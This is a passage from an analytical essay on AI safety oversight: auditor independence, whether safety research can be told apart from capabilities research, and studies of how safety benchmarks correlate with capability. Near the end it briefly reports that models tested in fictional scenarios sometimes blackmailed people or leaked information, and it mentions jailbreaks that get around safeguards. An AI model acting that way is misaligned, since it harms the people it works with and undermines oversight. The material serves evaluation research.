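Koivula and Tlaie raise the related objection that a failure in a widely used AI model could harm people all over the world at once, whereas car accidents are mostly local and separate, so an insurer can spread the risk across many drivers. They also argue that insurance needs robust liability laws, since an insurer has no reason to care about harm for which nobody can successfully sue. Insurers may also not want to cover AI risks, and some have asked for permission to exclude them from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests quickly.

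Developers could also shop for an insurer with low premiums and lenient audits. Losses on ordinary claims should eventually discourage insurers from competing this way. But an insurer that underpriced the risk of a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster could collect premiums for decades before anyone discovered the mistake, and the managers who set the price would probably have left by then. Compulsory insurance is therefore a promising way to pay for audits of moderate, frequent harms, but a weak one for the extreme risks that most concern many safety researchers.

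### Government institutes

Governments can also do the assessments themselves. Ministers or officials appoint the staff, taxpayers pay them, and no developer can dismiss them. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, making it larger than most of the nonprofits. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. Government assessors can also work with classified information, and Brundage and colleagues think the highest level of assurance would probably require governments to take part.

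This removes the commercial self-interest threat for the institute as a whole, though an individual tester may still hope for a better-paid job at an AI company. Where testing is voluntary, as it has mostly been, the institute also needs developers to give it access, so it has some of METR's reasons to stay on good terms with them. A legal right of access would solve that problem more completely for a public body than for a private auditor, because the developer couldn't choose another government.

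Political pressure is harder to remove. A government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may want to use their models, and ministers can cut the budget of an institute that embarrasses them. Pressure can also favor caution, because an official who approves a model that later causes a disaster may lose their job, while one who delays a harmless model probably won't. In either case, the pressure comes from the institute's employer, which is close to the advocacy threat IESBA describes for accountants.

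Political priorities also affect what institutes test. Brundage and colleagues observe that institutes often specialise in risks that match national priorities and security expertise. An institute might test thoroughly whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but give little attention to how the company makes decisions about safety. Few governments publish much about their assessments, and even the UK's institute, which publishes more than most, releases a limited amount. Secrecy is reasonable for some security tests, but it means that outsiders can't tell whether an institute found nothing or withheld its findings.

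A government could hire licensed private auditors, fund them with a compulsory levy, and give their full reports to both a regulator and the developer's insurer. The developer would no longer control the auditors' appointment or pay, and a lenient auditor would have to satisfy two readers with different interests. But the auditors, regulator and insurer might all rely on the same few experts, and changing who pays those experts wouldn't reveal problems they all overlook.

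The table shows how each design, used alone, would affect the five threats to independence.

| Design | Self-interest | Self-review | Advocacy | Familiarity | Intimidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays, with safeguards | Reduced, but the auditor still wants repeat work | Reduced by limits on consulting | Remains | Reduced by cooling-off periods | Remains, because the company can replace the auditor |
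| Common fund | Much reduced towards the company; new dependence on the fund | Depends on the fund's rules | May grow if the fund favours one school of thought | Reduced by rotation | Reduced, unless companies can withhold money or access |
| Licensed verifiers | Remains where the company chooses and pays | Reduced if the licence limits other work | Remains | Depends on the licence | Remains, but the state can punish leniency that it detects |
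| Compulsory insurance | Reversed up to the policy limit; weak above it | Remains if the insurer also advises on safeguards | Probably small | Remains in long relationships | Reduced, though the developer may change insurers |
| Government institute | Fees removed; hopes of a job in industry remain | Remains if the institute also helps design safeguards | May grow with political goals | Remains | Comes from ministers, and from companies where access is voluntary |

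## What it means for safety research to be separable from capabilities research

Budgets and permission to do research increasingly depend on what counts as safety work, and changing who appoints and pays auditors doesn't settle that question. Separability is the degree to which work can improve safety without also improving general capability. If separability is high, a government can ask a company to do more safety research and less capabilities research, but if it is low, the company could obey and change very little.

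### Quotas and exemptions

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to that amount and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

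One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The words "to date" also limited the pledge to compute OpenAI already had. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of its first-year compute is only 2.5% of its fourth-year compute. OpenAI had little need to stretch the definition of safety research, because nobody outside could check even the amount. A company facing an enforced quota would have more reason to stretch it.

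Several people have proposed quotas for safety research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Yoshua Bengio and others called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, gives a more detailed plan. It would require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. It assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly, which would double the effective amount of capabilities research.

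Other proposals would restrict capabilities research but let safety work continue. AI Futures Project also considers a rule that companies may use only older models to help with AI research. Ideally the rule would exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but the group would drop the exemption if companies could game it. The think tank IFP wants companies to shift resources away from automated AI research once it becomes dangerous enough, and use them to spread existing AI more widely or make further automation safer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. One possible condition for lifting it is that alignment researchers have succeeded for years at solving the problems they study. They would presumably have to work during the halt to build that record, and inspectors would have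 to distinguish their work from the research the agreement forbids.

Each of these rules gives someone a reason to relabel work. Suppose a company spends 5% of its compute on safety and a new law requires 25%. The easiest way to comply is to relabel existing projects as safety, such as work on making a model follow instructions more reliably. The incentive would be even stronger during a pause, because relabeling might be the only way to keep a research group running.

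### Five possible criteria

One could count research as safety research if the researcher intended to prevent harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts this kind of definition with one based on the methods of safety engineering, which leaves out some projects that aim to prevent harm. Intent is a poor guide to effects. A 2022 paper on training AI with human feedback was meant to make AI safer, but it acknowledged that progress in this area might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. A company can also employ sincere researchers to do work that it wants for other reasons.

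Sorting research by topic avoids guessing at motives. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the last of which covers wider problems such as malicious use. But they point out that a topic can sound like safety and still include a lot of capabilities work. A model can become more truthful because it knows more, because it is better at judging how sure to be, or because it stops asserting things it takes to be false. Knowing more is a capability, so a company could train a model on more textbooks and report the work as truthfulness research.

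OpenAI's pledge went to a particular team, which suggests a third criterion, that research counts as safety research if a safety team does it. But people on safety teams don't do only safety work. Leike also helped develop ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to the news site OODA Loop. Hendrycks, Mazeika and others built a set of text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, they modified a software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, and they acknowledged that this contributed to capabilities research. A company could also meet this criterion by moving a product group under the head of safety.

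Measured effects are harder to fake than job titles. But capabilities work often raises safety scores too, so a higher score is not enough to make something safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how accurately various models classified images against how well they noticed images unlike those they had trained on, an ability called anomaly detection. The more accurate models were generally better at anomaly detection too. If raising a safety score were enough, training a more accurate image classifier would count as safety research. Excluding all work that raises capability would be too strict, because it would rule out a method that made a model much safer and very slightly more capable.

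The remaining criterion is to compare the effect with what would have happened anyway. This is probably the best of the five, but it can mean asking either how much safety normally rises with a given gain in capability or whether someone else would soon have produced the same gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the second question to excuse the faster software, since other tools already offered similar speedups. They may well have been right, but if five teams each published a similar speedup in the same month, each could truthfully say that the field would have had it anyway. By this reasoning, no team would be responsible for it.

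### Capabilities externalities and the safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika's own proposal relies mainly on comparing safety gains with gains in general capabilities, which include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and making a series of decisions in ordinary environments. They argue that these capabilities can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model may avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues a harmful goal.

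A safety method with a capabilities externality therefore has a less certain effect on overall safety than one that leaves capability unchanged. These externalities can be easy to predict. For example, training a model on its users' preferences tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest training models on more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, which should have less of this effect.

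Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which they also loosely describe as a ratio. In practice, a researcher would measure how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes scores on tests of general capability, such as image classification or video games. Cautious researchers would aim for almost no effect on capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't oppose capabilities research, and they think setting safety against it is counterproductive.

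Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can rely on the rest of the field to advance capabilities. This is a better answer for a university group than for a frontier developer, whose own staff do much of the field's capabilities work.

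### Calculating the excess safety gain

The comparison with what normally happens can be written as a formula. Let ΔS be the gain in a safety score, ΔC the gain in a capability score, and β the number of points by which safety normally rises for each point of capability. Then:

excess safety gain = ΔS − βΔC

The table uses made-up methods and assumes that β is 0.5.

| Method | Safety gain | Capability gain | Safety gain expected from capability | Excess safety gain |
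|---|---|---|---|---|
| General upgrade | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Pure safety method | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed method | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Method that damages the model | 0 | −6 | −3 | 3 |

The general upgrade raises the safety score more than the pure safety method does, but none of that gain is excess, because any equally large capability gain would normally bring the same improvement. A company that advertised the 4 points as a safety achievement would be safetywashing, or presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

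The last row shows a weakness of the formula. A method that makes a model less capable without changing its safety score gets the same excess as a real safety method. The resulting model is safer than most models of its ability, but a developer could get much the same result by using an older model that was unusually safe for its time. It is therefore better to report the safety and capability gains alongside the excess. A ratio of safety gain to capability gain would be undefined for the pure safety method, because its capability gain is zero.

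The calculation assumes that β is known and stays the same as models improve. If β is between 0.3 and 0.7, the general upgrade's excess is between −1.6 and 1.6, while the pure safety method's is still 3. This is a good practical reason to prefer methods with small externalities, since their results depend less on β. Researchers usually have to estimate β from existing models, as later studies of safety benchmarks have done, and those models already include safety work. If the developers of more capable models also tend to work harder on safety, the estimate of β will be too high and the formula will underestimate the contribution of new safety methods.

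A point must also be worth the same everywhere on the scale. Hendrycks and Mazeika elsewhere measure reliability in "nines", so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two. On this measure, improving from 50% to 53% adds about 0.03 nines, while improving from 96% to 99% adds 0.6, over 20 times as much for the same three points.

Finally, the calculation is reliable only if both scores measure what they are meant to measure. If the safety score measures the wrong thing, an excess is little evidence of improved safety. A single capability score can miss an externality, because a method might leave image classification unchanged but make a model much better at programming. The calculation also covers only the tested model, but other people may use the same technique to make their own models more capable.

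### Two completed questionnaires

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a 15-question form, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Six of the questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, and name a way it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. They also tick boxes to show whether, for example, the work advances a task that capabilities researchers usually study, or improves safety as a consequence of improving capabilities. No single answer is meant to be decisive.

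In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) completed the form for a method of reading and altering a model's internal activity, for instance to detect lies. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so they presumably understood the questions. The group answered the question about balance by saying that the underlying model stays fixed, so the work is "not improving general capabilities in any broad way". They said the work could do harm if it led people to worry less about AI being deceptive and race harder to build it.

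Neither answer mentions some relevant results in the same paper, so someone who read only the form wouldn't know that the answers are open to dispute. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On five standard question-answering tests, reading the model's internal activity instead of its answers also worked better than giving the model a few worked examples. They could reasonably argue that the model already contained the right answers and their method only revealed them. But someone who wants correct answers would probably see a more capable system.

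*The Expertise Problem* (2022) examines how an AI system should learn from human feedback when the people training it differ in expertise. The researchers tested ways of choosing whom to ask, using simulated teachers and simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. In their form, they write much more frankly that better methods of learning from feedback could hasten existential risk and allow people with less expertise to train AI for antisocial purposes. They expect the benefits to outweigh the harm but are unsure, and refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing argument.

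This form describes how the work might do harm and how confident its authors are, which few ordinary papers do. But it doesn't estimate the size of either effect. The authors admit that their view of the balance depends largely on whether improving this whole family of methods is good, which cart-and-pole experiments can't determine.

Someone who compared only the forms would probably conclude that *Representation Engineering* had the smaller externality. That may be true, but the forms might differ only because one set of authors was more willing to volunteer doubts. A funder that used the forms to allocate grants would penalise frankness, and applicants would soon learn to write shorter answers. The questions about balance also don't require measurements. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, conclude on their form that their framework promotes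 safety more than it hinders it. Their paper is conceptual, so they had nothing to measure, but almost any author could write the same sentence.

Authors also decide what counts as part of their work. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a form for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by attacking it during training. They noted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models, but they left the boxes about capabilities blank, partly because that use wasn't part of the paper. This is fair to the original researchers, but externalities that appear only in later work may never be recorded on any form.

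### Total risk

A method can improve the balance and still increase total risk. With β at 0.5, a method that adds 6 points of safety and 10 of capability has an excess of 1. But if each point of capability adds one unit of risk and each point of safety removes one, the method raises total risk by 4 units. The formula can also be too strict. If each point of capability adds a quarter of a unit of risk and each point of safety still removes one, the general upgrade in the table reduces total risk by 2 units despite having no excess.

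These results differ because β describes how safety scores usually change as models become more capable, while total risk depends on how dangerous the extra capability is. We have no reason to expect the two to match. This objection applies only to Hendrycks and Mazeika's method, since they also want researchers to show that their work has reduced total risk.

The main reply is that nobody can estimate how one paper changes the chance of a catastrophe, while most research groups can run a safety test and a capability test. The objection also applies only to methods that raise capability, since these require a judgement about how dangerous capability is. A method that makes a model safer without changing its capability improves the balance and reduces total risk, however dangerous capability turns out to be. That supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious advice to avoid externalities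 altogether.

For a whole company or country, total risk is the better measure, because a developer could improve its balance between safety and capabilities every year while building systems that nobody could control. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and compares the options by the total probability of catastrophe. In the main scenario, the developer starts with 5% of its compute on safety and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51%. The 75% is an assumption taken from AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan stresses that the results depend on judgements about risk and are not estimates of it.

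The model also shows that slowing capabilities research has two opposing effects on total risk. It gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people to the dangers of each level for longer. A test of individual research methods can't capture this trade-off.

AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors eventually estimate the risk from each company and that the government set a limit on it, perhaps 1% a month at first. It concedes that such estimates are subjective and that companies would press assessors to lower them. Regulators therefore have to choose between a measure that is easier to check and one closer to what they care about.

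### Who should apply the test

Authors know their work best, but even careful ones can judge it too generously. The self-review threat applies to them much as it does to auditors, and a quota would add a strong financial interest. If a company's right to continue a project depended on classifying it as safety research, the company should not make the final decision about the classification.

A regulator has less reason to be generous, but AI Futures Project doubts that one could distinguish safety research from capabilities research well, because companies know much more about their own research and most of it probably mixes the two. It would rather require companies to publish the results and code of any work they count towards a safety quota, with limited exceptions such as details of a model's architecture. A company that did capabilities research under the safety label would then pay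 for it and share the benefits with its competitors. The requirement would start at perhaps 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if all of it effectively went to capabilities, and rise if the system worked.

This is a clever way to discourage deliberate relabelling, because no one has to judge what each project is for. But when sincere safety researchers accidentally discover something that makes models more capable, publishing it lets every developer use it. Companies may also keep their most advanced systems out of the published work to protect trade secrets, which could make the research less relevant to the systems that most need it.

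AI Futures Project's alternative is to have outside auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights from it. The quota would change with that gain. For example, if auditors judged that a fifth of the value of a company's safety compute went to capabilities, they might credit only four-fifths of that compute. The company would then need to devote about 31% of its compute to safety to get credit for 25%. It would have some reason to choose projects with small capabilities benefits, but also to dispute every estimate.

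It would be reasonable for authors to explain how their work might affect capabilities, and for someone else to choose the tests and run them on the model before and after the change. The tester should fix β before seeing the results, since a small change in β can change a project's classification from a general upgrade to a safety method. Repeating a random share of the measurements, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would discourage careless or invented numbers. The tester should also have no stake in how the test classifies a project. This is hard to arrange because many qualified testers are safety researchers themselves, and a strict test might reclassify some of their own work.

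## Testing safety benchmarks for correlation with capabilities

Comparing a method's safety gain with its capability gain only works if the safety score measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by checking whether, across dozens of existing models, the more capable ones also scored better on benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. They did on about half of the benchmarks, so a developer could raise its safety scores on those just by training a larger model. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, and the test quantifies their earlier idea of a safety-capabilities balance.

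### How the test works

The test requires a single capability score for each model. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions. Anyone can download the models they used, which come from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

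The researchers rescaled the scores on each of the 12 benchmarks to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models out the most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This direction of greatest spread is called the first principal component, and a model's weighted sum is its capabilities component. One of the authors suspects that a plain average would give very similar results, according to the discussion under the team's blog post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*.

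One number can summarise scores on 12 benchmarks only if the scores are strongly correlated. If every pair of *n* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component captures [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n* of the total variation. For 12 uncorrelated benchmarks, it would capture about 8%. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.744 among the chat models, which would give 77% if every pair had that correlation. The full preprint reports 73.8% for chat models and 76.9% for base models. The remaining quarter or so of the variation includes, for example, a model being unusually good at mathematics for its general level.

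For each safety benchmark, the researchers arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation with the capabilities component. A rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the formula is:

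ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For five models, this simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/20.

| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Σ*d*² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on benchmark A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Rank on benchmark B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.3 |

Benchmark A's ranking of the models differs from their capability ranking only in the order of two neighbours, so someone who already knew how capable the models were would learn very little from it. Benchmark B's ranking depends much more on something other than capability, which could be safety or chance.

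Five models are too few to tell whether B's correlation with capability is due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 41 have a correlation of at least 0.3 with capability, so a meaningless benchmark would match or exceed B's correlation about a third of the time. With 26 independent models, a meaningless benchmark would have a correlation beyond 0.39 in either direction only about 5% of the time. The 26 chat models aren't really independent, because eight are from the Qwen family and five are Llamas.

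There is no natural cut-off for a high correlation. For comparison, Ren and colleagues mention that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 0.815. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

The team also estimated the compute used to train each model, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of words). Among base models, compute and the capabilities component correlate at 0.965, so a benchmark that correlates strongly with one will usually correlate strongly with the other. If two measures correlate with a third at *a* and *b*, their correlation with each other must lie within √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)] of *ab*. The reading test QuALITY correlates at 0.905 with the capabilities component among base models, so its correlation with compute must be at least 0.76 if the compute estimates cover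 the same models.

The conclusions differ somewhat between the two versions of the paper. In the abstract for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Ren and colleagues recommend that safety research prioritise metrics that aren't highly correlated with scale. In the full preprint, they go further and propose defining AI safety, within machine learning, as a set of research goals empirically separable from general capabilities.

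### Results by area

The table shows some of the preprint's results, rounded to two decimal places. For calibration, the researchers used accuracy on the same questions in place of the capabilities component.

| Area | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | – |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that exceeds human ability) | GPQA | 0.78 | 0.80 |
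| | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| | MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | RMS calibration error | 0.20 | 0.03 |
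| Resistance to attack | ANLI, fixed trick questions | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| | Jailbreaks computed from the model (GCG) | −0.28 | −0.62 |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP | −0.89 | −0.91 |

The high correlation for human preferences fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's point that users prefer smarter models. ETHICS tests a kind of knowledge, namely whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction between knowledge and behaviour tentatively, and warn against using it in place of a measurement.

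The calibration results are easier to explain, because the difference comes from the formulas. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. In the simplest case, where a model always states the same confidence, the Brier score is:

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. Only the first measures calibration, and the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to every answer. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is much better, at 0.098. RMS calibration error uses only the first term, so it ranks the first model higher.

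How closely resistance to attack correlates with capability also depends on the test. Researchers built ANLI from questions that fooled the best models of the time, but more capable models now tend to get them right. AdvGLUE adds typos and distracting sentences to an older set of questions, but its correlation with capability (0.66) is about the same as for the unaltered questions (0.62), so these changes seem to have done little to separate robustness from capability. Tests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, give quite different results.

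The preprint states that using base models instead of chat models generally doesn't change the findings markedly. This is true for many benchmarks, but in the table both bias tests change sign, and the correlation for jailbreaks written by people goes from −0.31 for chat models to −0.79 for base models. A likely reason for the jailbreak difference is that base models haven't been trained to refuse, so the more capable ones follow harmful requests more competently. After chat training, resistance depends more on how the developer did the training. The jailbreak result therefore partly reflects how developers had trained these particular models by 2024.

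Members of the team had also helped build some of the benchmarks they tested. Of these, MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and the set of harmful requests used for the jailbreak tests came out well, but ETHICS, which two of them had helped build, came out badly. The test is mechanical enough that the team would have found it hard to favour its own benchmarks, except in choosing which ones to include.

### Differences between models and the effect of research

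The correlation test compares different models, whereas a safety researcher typically changes one model and measures it again, and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a new technique raises one model's TruthfulQA score by ten points and leaves its capability scores unchanged. If TruthfulQA measures truthfulness at all, that looks like a safety gain, even though the benchmark correlates strongly with capability across models.

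Ren and colleagues partly accept this, noting that the Brier score may isolate calibration quite well when researchers compare techniques on a single model. But they reply that rules about holding the model constant tend not to last. Early researchers on image corruption proposed scores that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted towards scores without that control. They also cite BBQ, a test of social bias whose designers included unambiguous questions only as a comparison. Performance on those questions correlates at 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

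This reply is about researchers' habits and commercial pressure rather than logic. A journal or an auditor could require before-and-after measurements, and would then have less need for a benchmark uncorrelated with capability.

A reader of the team's blog post pointed out that the correlation may partly reflect extra safety work on the more capable models, as may estimates of how much safety normally rises with capability. The reader added that the sign can change when developers adopt a new technique. Suppose that, among five models, the more capable ones know more about weapons, so capability and safety have a correlation of −1. Developers then remove this knowledge from the two most capable models, which become the two safest, with the less capable of the two still the safer. The correlation is now 0.5 on the same questions. Someone who wanted a low correlation could also get one by choosing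 which models to test.

One author agreed that the correlations don't show any intrinsic or causal connection, and said the team doesn't claim the correlations will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. The author described them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and thought the method makes most sense within one class of models trained with the same mix of techniques. That restriction is sensible, but a single class may contain few models, which makes the correlation less precise.

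### Noise and benchmarks built to pass

A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability because it measures safety or because its scores are noisy. In the usual model of measurement error, if the capability score is free of noise, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the benchmark's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. So a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.25 would have an observed correlation of 0.4, right at the threshold for a low correlation. Making the same benchmark longer and more reliable would raise its observed correlation above that threshold.

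MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions, may have this problem. Most chat models score close to 100% on it, so a handful of questions can determine their ranking. Its correlation with capability is 0.47.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a benchmark is good. It also matters whether the benchmark's results agree with other measures of the same property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests this agreement across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models fairly consistently, but those labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations with each other near or below zero. If two bias benchmarks rank models differently, it is not very reassuring that neither correlates with capabilities. The study doesn't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made,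 since a concept like bias may have several dimensions.

It's also easy to design a benchmark that passes without measuring safety, such as a count of how often a model uses the letter *e*. Or one could take any existing benchmark and subtract the score that a model's capability predicts. The remainder would have a correlation with capabilities close to zero by construction, even if it were mostly noise.

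Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and aim for a low one, which gives designers some reason to choose a scoring method that lowers it. Even a designer who doesn't intend to cheat might try several methods and keep the one with the lowest correlation. On TruthfulQA, the correlation varies widely with the scoring method. Among chat models, it is 0.81 for the multiple-choice version. It falls to 0.33 if a judge instead rates only whether the model's written answers are truthful, but a model can do well on that version by declining to comment. When the score also rewards informative answers, the correlation rises to 0.73.

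A benchmark can correlate strongly with capabilities and still be of little use for marketing. If a group of models all score between 90% and 91%, their order may match capability perfectly, but nobody could advertise a larger model as a great advance in safety. A commenter on the blog post suggested looking at how much the score rises with capability, as well as or instead of the correlation. The author who replied largely agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this. A safety technique would also stand out more on a benchmark where scores are this close, though scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to quality.

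### Properties that improve or worsen with scale

The blog post recommends that safety researchers focus on problems that will remain as models become more capable, and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. The title refers to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to beat clever methods that don't. The argument is strongest when safety research has little money or compute. If a property will improve anyway, work on it brings the improvement forward by perhaps a year or two, while work on a neglected problem may make a lasting difference.

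But a rank correlation doesn't show how fast a property improves, or whether it ever becomes good enough. Suppose each new model makes half as many dangerous mistakes per task as the one before, while people give it ten times as many tasks. The correlation between capability and safety per task is perfect, but the number of dangerous mistakes grows fivefold with each model. Safety researchers would have good reason to work on a property like this.

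A benchmark can also correlate with capability because it fails to capture the safety problem. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, is the clearest case. Its designers wanted questions hard enough for experiments on whether people can get true answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. A model's own score on the questions measures how much science it knows. An oversight experiment measures how much a given method helps the human supervisors, and GPQA's correlation with capability doesn't show whether that improvement also correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations don't isolate such an effect. That is a fair criticism of the evaluations, but a weaker reason to abandon the research area.

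The team concedes that a high correlation might mean a benchmark has failed to capture how a property could vary independently of capability. It also warns that correlations change over time. TruthfulQA appeared to correlate less with scale in weaker models, and the team expects that sycophancy may change in the same way.

A negative correlation means that models score worse on safety as they become more capable. WMDP tests knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and a model scores as safer the fewer questions it answers correctly. More capable models answer more questions correctly on most subjects, so the correlation of −0.89 is almost inevitable. Ren and colleagues consider such a benchmark hard to misuse for safetywashing, because improving a model's general capabilities worsens its score. The worsening scores make WMDP a useful warning of a growing risk.

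*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that people may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. It would be odd to credit GPT-2's developers for that inability. Benchmarks that correlate negatively with capabilities can also mislead, because a company could score well on them simply by releasing a weak model. They are most informative for comparing models of similar capability, which is also the reasoning behind the excess safety gain.

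### Later studies

All the models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and they mostly answered questions rather than acting as agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, which is consistent with the earlier finding that GPQA measures capability.

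R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they are unsafe. Its correlation with capability depends heavily on how one scores it:

| Score on R-Judge | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (the headline score) | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | Being right about both safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 0.49 |
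| Specificity | Recognising safe records as safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Specificity would easily pass the correlation test, but a model that called every record safe would get a perfect specificity score. On the headline score, a model that called every record unsafe would get 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the different kinds of error separately.

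Another problem with AgentHarm is that it measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. The score doesn't show how much of this result was due to the model refusing the tasks and how much to it being unable to do them.

The study also showed how unreliable correlations from small samples can be. Among the first seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

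Wang and colleagues also measured how capability correlated with behavior in other tests. More capable models did better on customer-service tasks (0.60). They behaved worse in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44), but this correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers enlarged the sample from 21 models to 40. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for jailbreak resistance, but they used different attacks and older models, so it's hard to know whether the relationship has changed.

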